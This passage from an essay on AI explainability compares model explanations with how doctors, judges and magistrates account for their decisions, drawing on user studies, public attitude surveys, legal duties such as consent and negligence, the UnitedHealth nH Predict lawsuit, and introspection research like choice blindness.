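Being able to read the model also helped the researchers, who saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the misleading apartments. Similarly, the doctors who edited the pneumonia model could examine one curve at a time without having to decide about a patient. Someone who inspects a model before anyone uses it may benefit from details that would distract a person making a single decision. So a hospital might do better to have a few doctors study its model carefully than to show every doctor an explanation with every prediction.

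The reply is less convincing for people who have to catch mistakes case by case. The red message helped people by giving them information about the apartment, not about the model. People who saw it did about as well with a black box as with a transparent model. A hospital could give its doctors similar warnings about unusual patients without making its model any easier to understand.

Jabbour's trial is even harder for defenders of explanations to account for, because the explanations pointed to the fault and clinicians' accuracy did not recover. She thinks researchers need better ways to communicate a model's reasons to clinicians, and she may be right. But if defenders can blame the format after every failure, no experiment could count against their view. They need to say in advance which format should help with which task. The radiology study gives them some reason for hope, but one study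 of lay readers does not show that clinicians would catch a biased model.

### Contesting a decision

Participants in the apartment experiments and Jabbour's trial were not contesting decisions about themselves, so the results may not apply to people who are. A refused loan applicant can recognise a wrong entry in her payment record without having to judge the lender's model in general or being able to predict its other decisions. But she would find it much harder to spot bias from a single refusal letter.

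Most people want the chance to appeal, whether or not they would succeed. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024 about what would make them more comfortable with AI. Of these, 65% chose procedures for appealing decisions, and 61% chose information about how AI systems had made decisions about them.

### What people choose when explanation costs accuracy

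The same survey asked people to choose between explanation and accuracy, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. In an earlier round, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 10% put accuracy first, 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances even if it made the decision less accurate, and 22% always wanted one. The largest group, 31%, said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. That share had risen to 37% by late 2024.

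This last answer does not mention that humans might make more mistakes, so people who chose it did not have to say how much accuracy they would give up. The question was also about AI decisions in general, and people may want different things from a decision about a cancer scan and one about a job application.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries in which people considered specific cases. In 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they chose between three systems. The first explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.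 The jurors voted as follows:

| | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The organisers had tried to choose jurors whose views matched those in a national survey, and at the start 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions.

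The jurors' reasons suggest that they cared about what an explanation would be for. In the group discussions of kidney matching, one remark was "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried more about biased data and thought an explanation could help an offender change or start a conversation about the decision.

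The difference between medicine and the other fields may be partly due to which witnesses the jurors heard. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other two cases, the witnesses were people who might use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people whose applications or futures depended on them. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show what people would want if the most accurate system were only slightly better.

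*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a preference for accuracy outside medicine too. In seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK, participants generally considered explanations important, especially when a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce. They rated explanations as important at every level of model accuracy they were asked about, from 60% to 90%.

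Two of the studies then had participants move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They did this for five uses of AI, including hiring and allocating vaccines. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. They could still want explanations most in high-stakes cases, because people with more to lose may want more of both.

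The preference was modest, though. Based on the reported statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the scale, even though the AI at the explainable end was "not at all accurate". Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions may have made accuracy more attractive by describing it in terms of making fewer mistakes.

So the public does not have a single preference that a lawmaker could apply to every decision. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanations should differ between fields. People may also choose explanations partly for benefits that explanations do not provide. One Coventry juror feared that doctors would follow a very accurate machine even when it was wrong, especially if it gave no explanation. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians who got explanations were still misled by the biased models.

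## What doctors, judges and juries must explain

A jury in an American criminal trial can convict someone without giving reasons, but the judge who decides the sentence must explain it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues surveyed American law on human decision-makers and found that the rules on who must explain a decision, and when, vary a great deal. People who want machines to meet "the human standard" therefore have several standards to choose from, including some that have little to do with giving reasons.

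### When American law asks for reasons

A judge has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect a mistake or an improper motive and challenge it. The same judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, because the law leaves that decision largely to her discretion. Nobody can make jurors explain why they believed a witness, however much the verdict matters. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for exempting jurors. If jurors had to answer to the public, they might prefer a popular verdict to a legally correct one. And if the losing side could attack the jurors' reasoning, cases would take longer and people would have less confidence in the results.

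A government agency that adopts a new policy must explain the change publicly. When it later applies the policy to a particular case, courts usually presume that the decision is correct, and the agency only has to show that it was not arbitrary or random. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, but it did not end deference to agencies' factual and policy judgements. Some national security decisions may need no explanation.

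Under strict liability, the decision-maker's reasons make no difference. If a badly designed product injures someone, she can recover damages from the manufacturer regardless of how it chose the design. The purpose is to make manufacturers inspect and test their products, since they have the expertise to do so and their customers presumably do not.

In most discrimination cases, the person who complains must offer some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In cases about jury selection, employment and housing, statistics can be enough if they show that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender. The law can also stop requiring reasons for a decision. Before 1969, Americans had to show that their spouse had done something wrong, such as adultery, to get a divorce. Every state now lets couples divorce without explaining why, because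 people came to see the decision as private.

### Three conditions for demanding an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that society generally expects an explanation only when three conditions hold. One is that the decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses his own money need not reveal his strategy, but one who loses a client's money may have to. Another is that knowing the decision was wrong would be useful, such as for compensating the victim or deciding better next time. A casino has no reason to ask a gambler why he made a winning bet at roulette, because it cannot get the money back and the situation will not repeat.

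Finally, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. The decision-maker may have used irrelevant information, like a surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or ignored relevant information, like a lender who refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. Sometimes the result itself is suspicious, as when a self-driving car suddenly leaves an empty road. The decision-maker may also have an incentive to do harm. Company directors can enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so people may want them to explain their decisions in advance even if nothing looks wrong.

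Anyone who sues in an American court must meet similar conditions. She must have an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and she must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to respond. All three conditions can be met to different degrees, so an explanation may be justified when the injury is serious but there is little evidence of a mistake, or when the evidence is strong but the harm is minor.

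Requiring a reason to suspect an error before an explanation is owed disadvantages people who face a black box, because they may need the explanation to discover the error. If a hospital had used the unedited pneumonia model, an asthmatic patient would have learned only that she was at low risk. American lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for a refusal whether or not the applicant suspects a mistake. The three conditions also fail to explain how the law treats juries. A wrongful conviction meets all three, yet jurors do not have to explain their verdict. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that social norms, costs and "a degree of historical accident" also shape the law.

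### What each medical duty checks

New medical graduates have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this sensible. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, and explaining becomes less worthwhile as her error rate falls and her time becomes more valuable. Supervision depends directly on what a junior doctor says about her own thinking. It can reveal that she reached a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, which might lead her to a wrong one with the next patient.

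The patient record also contains the doctor's own account, but she writes it before anyone knows how the case will turn out. Many hospitals and clinics require notes on each visit, partly so that doctors can explain their decisions later. Most people who make decisions at work don't have to document them. A doctor who wrote nothing down could still try to answer questions from memory, but software may keep no information about a decision unless its designers planned for it.

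Informed consent is the duty that most resembles an explanation to the patient, but it concerns the treatment more than the doctor's reasoning. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a list of what a doctor agrees to do when she takes on a patient, including explaining the treatment options, obtaining informed consent and providing the highest standard of care. The list does not require her to describe how she reached her opinion.

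The leading British case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby would be large. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

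The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The obstetrician made a value judgement that should have been Montgomery's. She could have avoided this by giving Montgomery the figures and the alternative, without explaining her own thought process. A hospital could likewise tell patients how often a model is wrong and what their alternatives are, even if nobody understood how the model worked.

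Under negligence law, a doctor must meet the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution required of a professional. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that a wrong diagnosis does not by itself show that a doctor fell short of this standard, because careful doctors also make wrong diagnoses. Courts therefore ask what information she considered or ignored and how she reasoned from it. She gives a narrative account, which the court can compare with how a reasonable doctor would have behaved.

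Reed and colleagues doubt that performance statistics can replace this story. Someone who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still knows little about how it handled one patient. The choice of statistic matters too, since self-driving cars could have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones.

Two English cases suggest that the doctor's story is less important than Reed and colleagues imply. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down, and medical opinion was divided on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Under this test, other doctors can supply the reasons that justify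 a treatment, and a doctor who followed an accepted practice out of habit might be as safe from liability as one who had thought it through.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy who had trouble breathing in hospital. A doctor failed to come when a nurse called her, and the boy suffered brain damage that a breathing tube would have prevented. The doctor said that she would not have inserted a tube even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. The House of Lords had to decide whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent. It held that other doctors' approval is not always enough to clear a doctor of negligence, because judges may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. But it found that the doctor's supporting experts had a defensible view, and the hospital won.

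The court in *Bolitho* had to rely on the doctor's word about what she would have done. If a model had been used instead, the court could have entered the boy's details and seen its recommendation, provided that someone had kept the same version. The court would still have needed experts to judge whether the recommendation was defensible. That question is about normative reasons, and neither the doctor's memory nor a method for explaining models can settle it.

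Other checks on doctors depend even less on what they say about their reasoning. A licensing authority checks a doctor's training and exam results before she practises, and can later take away her licence. An audit of outcomes compares her patients' deaths and complications with those of other doctors, ideally after allowing for how ill the patients were. It can identify a dangerous surgeon even if her explanations are convincing. In peer review, colleagues examine particular cases and can ask her why she acted as she did, but they can also look at the records and test results themselves. Having several kinds of check is useful because people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions.

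### Which of these duties apply to a model

American law treats some medical software differently if a clinician can follow its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the program. An explanation can therefore replace FDA review if the software also meets the other conditions.

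The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images, so the knee X-ray model would count as a device however well radiologists understood its concepts. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that makers describe in plain language how their program works, what data they used to develop it and how they tested it. The agency also thought that clinicians making urgent decisions would not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so a readable model that warned of sepsis would not have qualified for the exemption. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, including its approach to programs that offer only one recommendation, but guidance cannot change the condition in the Act.

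The Act assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad. Jabbour's trial gives reason to doubt this. An exemption based on clinicians' ability to review a program would be better justified if the program's makers had to test whether clinicians caught its mistakes.

The table compares the duties of doctors with similar demands on a model or the organisation that uses it.

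| Duty | What it asks of a doctor | Matching demand on a model or its operator | Whether a rule imposes it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Explain decisions to a senior colleague | Have clinicians check the reasons for each output during a trial period | No general US rule |
| Patient record | Write down findings and decisions | Store the input, output and model version for each case | The EU AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest; no general US rule |
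| Informed consent | Describe material risks and alternatives | Tell patients that a model influenced the advice and how often it is wrong | Some US states require notice of certain uses, but there is no general duty to give error rates |
| Standard of care | Act in a way that responsible colleagues could defend | Show that it was reasonable to rely on the model for this patient | Negligence law applies to clinicians and hospitals, and product liability may apply to the maker |
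| Licensing | Qualify before practising | Pass an independent review before use | The FDA reviews many medical devices, but not exempt software |
| Peer review | Answer colleagues' questions about cases | Let outside experts examine the model and its mistakes | No general rule, though a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit |
| Audit of outcomes | Accept comparison with other doctors' results | Monitor results for each group of patients | Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA; no general US duty to audit accuracy |

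Only the requirements in the first and sixth rows clearly call for an explanation of how the model reached its outputs. An operator could meet most of the others by keeping records, testing the model and telling patients what the tests found.

### How a court questioned UnitedHealth about its model

When an institution uses a model, a court can ask the institution for reasons instead. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises a lawsuit brought in 2023 by Gene Lokken's family and another family. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the American government's health insurance for older people, from a UnitedHealthcare affiliate. After he had spent a month in a nursing facility, his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer said he could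 safely go home, although his therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He stayed, paying about $150,000, until he died about a year later.

The families blame nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company. They say it compared a patient with 6 million others by diagnosis, age and living situation, then estimated how long he would need care and when he should leave. They also say that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal, and that staff could not show its reports to patients or doctors because the reports were proprietary. A patient who asked why his cover was ending could not have learned what the program had predicted or why.

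UnitedHealth disputes this. It says that only medical directors decide on coverage and that the tool helps staff suggest and plan care, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's plan did not cover his care after the denial, but rejects most of the other allegations.

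The most widely quoted figure in the case is weak evidence. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* repeats the families' claim that the model has a 90% error rate. According to Medscape, the families base this on denials that were reversed after a medical professional reviewed them, and only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials and won 18, nobody would know whether the other 9,980 were right, so the overall share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. And if UnitedHealth is right that medical directors make the decisions, the mistakes are the directors' rather than the model's.

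In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode most of the claims, but he let two contract claims go ahead. The question in those claims was whether the insurer had kept the promise in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families do not have to prove that the program's prediction for Lokken was wrong, or find out why it made it. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid as much if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. On this theory, even a member with no wrongly denied claims got less than she paid for.

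The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to identify the developers and the members of its internal AI review board, and to provide the board's documents about nH Predict. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins wanted records going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, because a change in the company's practices could be evidence. She cited an October 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not show that nH Predict caused the denials, since the company could have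 changed its policies at the same time.

UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract dispute. This makes sense if the question is who made the decisions, but it probably leaves the families unable to run the program on Lokken's details, change one of them and see whether it would have given him more time. They may learn what managers wanted from nH Predict, but not how it assessed any particular patient.

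The order also shows how much work it can take to get reasons from an institution. UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end cover, so the judge ordered it to name those involved in the cases of 300 patients. She gave the company 21 days to produce everything. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got another month because there were tens of thousands of documents, and it later asked for more time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. In September 2026, the court extended another deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians.

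Medscape reported in 2023 that new federal rules would stop Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of a patient's individual circumstances, and would require a physician to review any denial on medical grounds. Such rules cannot ensure that the physician thinks about the case. A ProPublica investigation cited by CBS News found that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months through a process that used AI. The most revealing documents in the UnitedHealth case may therefore be those on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors, which Elkins also ordered the company to produce. If employees lost their jobs for departing from the predictions, a physician's signature on a denial would be poor evidence that a physician had made the decision.

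## How much of human expert reasoning is explicit

Even when a physician makes a decision herself, she may not give the real reasons for it. She may recognise an illness without being able to say how. She may sincerely name a symptom that had no effect on her judgement. Or she may know why she decided and tell the patient something else. Each possibility calls for a different check, though people who describe human beings as black boxes often fail to distinguish them. Testing a physician on cases with known answers can show whether she has knowledge that she cannot put into words. Finding out whether she is mistaken about her reasons requires comparing what she says with what she does. Internal documents may reveal reasons she is hiding, which is why the families suing UnitedHealth asked for so many.

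### Knowledge that experts cannot state

People can use some knowledge that they cannot state, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the face well enough for a stranger to do the same. An experienced doctor may recognise a rash in the same way, and think about its features only when a student asks. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play got better at finding its moves although nobody had told them the concepts behind them.

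*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which people solved a problem without knowing how they had done it. They had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Asked how they got it, they said things like "It just dawned on me". Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them said this hint had helped them, although it helped nobody.

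An expert with tacit knowledge doesn't have to give false reasons. She can honestly say, "It just dawned on me." The people who credited the useless hint, by contrast, were mistaken about what had helped them.

Tacit knowledge makes it harder to build expert knowledge into a model, because experts cannot list signs they have never named. It is less of a problem for patients if their doctor is usually right, and a hospital can measure how often she is right without asking her to explain her reasoning.

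### Mistaken reports about causes

Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small experiments to find out whether people know what influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Position also affected the choice in a similar study of nightgowns with 378 people.

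In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

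Those answers may be more accurate than they look. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, then about half of those who said it after seeing the word pair did not need the hint, and their mother's detergent could have been the real reason. The experiment shows that some students were wrong, but not which ones.

A third set of students watched either a warm or a cold version of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made them dislike his accent, which was much the same in both versions. A recruiter could easily make the same mistake about a candidate.

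Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their judgements from what would plausibly have had an effect, rather than observing them. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so both groups may have relied on a common belief about what makes writing moving.

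This account implies that people often explain their decisions correctly, because they will name the real cause when it is prominent and plausible, even if they are only guessing. A doctor who operates because a scan shows a burst appendix will presumably say so. She is more likely to give the wrong reason when the real cause is something nobody would expect to matter, like the order in which she saw the patients.

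### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show errors only by comparing groups. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show them in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

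Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. The trick worked even when the faces were not alike. Most people went on to explain a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde, so that feature cannot have been the reason for their choice. But others mentioned a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so they were still describing their original choice.

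Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found that people also missed most swaps of jam and tea. They noticed no more than half even when the researchers swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

The researchers call this effect choice blindness. It is strong evidence that people can invent a reason without hesitating or feeling less sure, so we can't tell from a doctor's fluency whether her account is true. It is weaker evidence about how often people invent reasons in ordinary life, where nobody secretly reverses their decisions. The experiment does not establish the radical reading, which Johansson and colleagues mention, that invention is the norm and truthful reports are the exception. Patient records also give doctors some protection against this particular mistake, because a doctor whose notes say she advised against surgery is unlikely to defend having recommended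 it.

### What doctors say and what they prescribe

Researchers have also compared what doctors say about their decisions with the decisions themselves. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues tested 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, in 1993. Each doctor read descriptions of about 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and rated how likely she would be to prescribe a drug to lower it. Each description gave 13 facts, such as age, smoking and family history of heart disease. A computer had varied these almost independently, so the researchers could fit a weighted sum of the facts to each doctor's ratings and estimate how much each fact counted. On their common scale, a weight of 0 means that a fact had no influence, and a weight of 1 or -1 means that it alone determined the ratings. Afterwards, they asked the doctors how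 much each fact had influenced them. Usable ratings came from 33 doctors and usable interviews from 34.

| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings clearly showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

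The doctors were right about cholesterol, and most of those who mentioned diabetes were probably right too. Nearly all the doctors believed they had considered family history, but it clearly affected the ratings of only seven. Doctors who said they had ignored a fact usually had. They mostly erred by saying they had used facts that may not have affected their ratings.

Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that these risks mattered but could not weigh so many facts at once. If so, a doctor who cites family history is giving a good normative reason that was not her motivating reason. Medical education may make this more likely, because it gives doctors a plausible cause for every decision.

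Like LIME's weights, though, these weights are a post hoc explanation and may not describe how the doctor decided. If a doctor considered family history only when cholesterol was borderline, its average weight would be small even though it changed some of her decisions. The average weight for family history was slightly positive, so it may also have had a real effect that was too small for the statistics to detect.

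Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tested whether this kind of modelling had produced the mismatch and concluded that it had not. She also rejected the explanation that doctors know their own policies but cannot state them. Their accounts of their decisions matched the information they had looked at more closely than the information they had used. A doctor who checks a patient's family history, for example, may remember taking it into account even if it did not affect the decision.

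*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, however, suggests that doctors may know a little more about their behaviour than they say. In this study, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from a set that included other doctors'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had calculated from their decisions. If they knew only what they believed about themselves, they should have been better at recognising the policies they had stated.

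Harries's finding matters in negligence cases because a doctor could accurately tell the court what information she considered, even if she is wrong about which fact determined her decision. It is harder for her to tell a patient accurately why he did not get the drug, because that requires knowing which fact determined it.

The doctors were surprisingly open about their values. Of the 34, 19 said they were less likely to treat smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some wanted to withhold the drug until the patient gave up cigarettes. Others thought, in Evans and colleagues' words, "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" A patient might well object to this reason, but could at least argue against it.

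### Magistrates and the factors they do not mention

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether the defendant waits in custody or goes free, with or without conditions. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, found that factors outside bail law influenced some magistrates, who did not report them as important.

In Dhami's first study, 81 magistrates decided hypothetical cases that varied in nine ways, including the offence, the defendant's gender and the prosecution's request. Dhami compared three models of each magistrate's decisions. Two of them added up all nine factors. The third started with one factor and predicted custody or conditional bail if that factor pointed that way. If it did not, the model either predicted unconditional bail or used another factor, up to three in total.

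The simple model did best. For the 70 lay magistrates, who are volunteers rather than professional judges, it predicted 65% of the decisions that Dhami had held back for testing, compared with 59% and 63% for the other two models. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, it used only one factor. When Dhami asked the magistrates to rank all nine factors by importance, just 13 of those 61 put that factor first. Random rankings would have produced about seven matches. More experienced magistrates did not describe their decisions more accurately.

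Magistrates may still consider more than one thing, despite these numbers. The simple model and the better of its rivals fitted the lay magistrates' decisions almost equally well on the cases Dhami used to build the models, so decisions alone cannot show which process someone followed. The simple model also got about a third of the test cases wrong.

Dhami later studied bail decisions in two courts. According to *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, the simple model again did better than a more complex one based on the principles of due process. In the simple model, the judges were "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution or the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. So a judge could give legally respectable reasons for a bail decision that actually followed the prosecution's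 request.

But this does not hold for all judges. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) analysed 639 traffic court files and could not reproduce the simple model's advantage over models that weigh several factors. Their judges were professionals who sentenced hundreds of offenders a year, and sentencing is a different task from deciding on bail.

It is also unclear whether Dhami's magistrates were mistaken about which factors influenced them or concealed the ones they knew were not respectable. Her thesis distinguishes what legal decision-makers do, what they say in public and what they privately believe. Comparing magistrates' rankings with their decisions does not reveal what they privately believed, so it cannot distinguish self-deception from concealment. At least one magistrate, the chairman of a bench, was aware of how the answers might look.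 He wrote to Dhami that he was worried about her including race and hoped she was not trying to prove that white defendants got bail more often.

Psychologists can use a card trick to make people sincerely mistaken about their own reasons, but knowingly false reasons are harder to study because the person has a motive to hide the truth. To detect them, courts can rely on company documents or, in discrimination cases, statistics. An employer who always finds a reason to reject applicants of one race could be lying or deceiving himself, but the harm to the applicants is the same.

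### When people's reports are better

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant turned out to matter. Their selection is therefore less unfair than it sounds, but a collection of surprising influences is still a poor basis for estimating how often people are wrong in general.

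*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their experiments were vulnerable to demand characteristics, which are hints about what the researchers want to hear. It also objects to their comparison between participants and outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson took the similarity of the two groups' answers as a sign that participants were guessing. But if a participant does know why she did something, and the reason is obvious, an outsider will give the same answer.

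*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing, because people can introspect on the process of deciding but not on what caused that process. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softer. If its position made it feel softer, she has correctly described what happened in her mind and missed only the cause. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less reassuring to someone affected by the decision. If a magistrate finds defendants less trustworthy late in the day, a defendant needs to know that the time affected the judgment, not just that the magistrate found him untrustworthy.

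Psychologists who study problem-solving often ask people to think aloud while they work, because people who explain their reasoning afterwards tend to forget steps or invent them. A junior doctor who talks through a case with a senior colleague is doing something similar, and her account is probably more accurate than one she gives in court three years later. Thinking aloud can show that she noticed a patient's diabetes before she decided, but not how much it affected her decision.

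A duty to give reasons could also be useful if it changes the decision. Dhami found that race affected only five magistrates' decisions, and four of those were harsher towards white defendants. She suggests that magistrates may have guessed what she was looking for and consciously avoided using race. If so, expecting scrutiny changed their decisions. She also cites evidence that people use less information when they share responsibility with others, so someone who must personally defend a decision might use more. The change could be for the worse, because the easiest decision to defend is not always the right one. This is one reason to let juries keep their reasoning private.

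### The feeling of understanding an expert

If experts often misjudge their own reasons, outsiders can hardly know those reasons better, yet they seem to think they understand them. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on what they call the human black box. People read about a person or an algorithm that had to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three cases, people said they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's.

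Another group had to explain how the person or the algorithm would make the decision before rating their understanding of it. Trying to explain something often makes people realise how little they know. Their ratings fell for both, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the difference between the two ratings disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine that an expert's mind works like their own. Two further experiments support this. When participants read that even non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

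So a patient may be content with a brief explanation from her doctor because she fills in the rest herself. A longer explanation might make her realise that she had not understood. But these experiments measured how well people thought they understood, not whether they could predict what the expert would do. Imagining themselves in a doctor's place may help people predict that the doctor will stop a drug that makes a patient ill, but it may be a poor way to predict how the doctor will read a scan. People could overestimate how well they understand human experts and still understand them better than they understand algorithms.

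### What carries over to professionals

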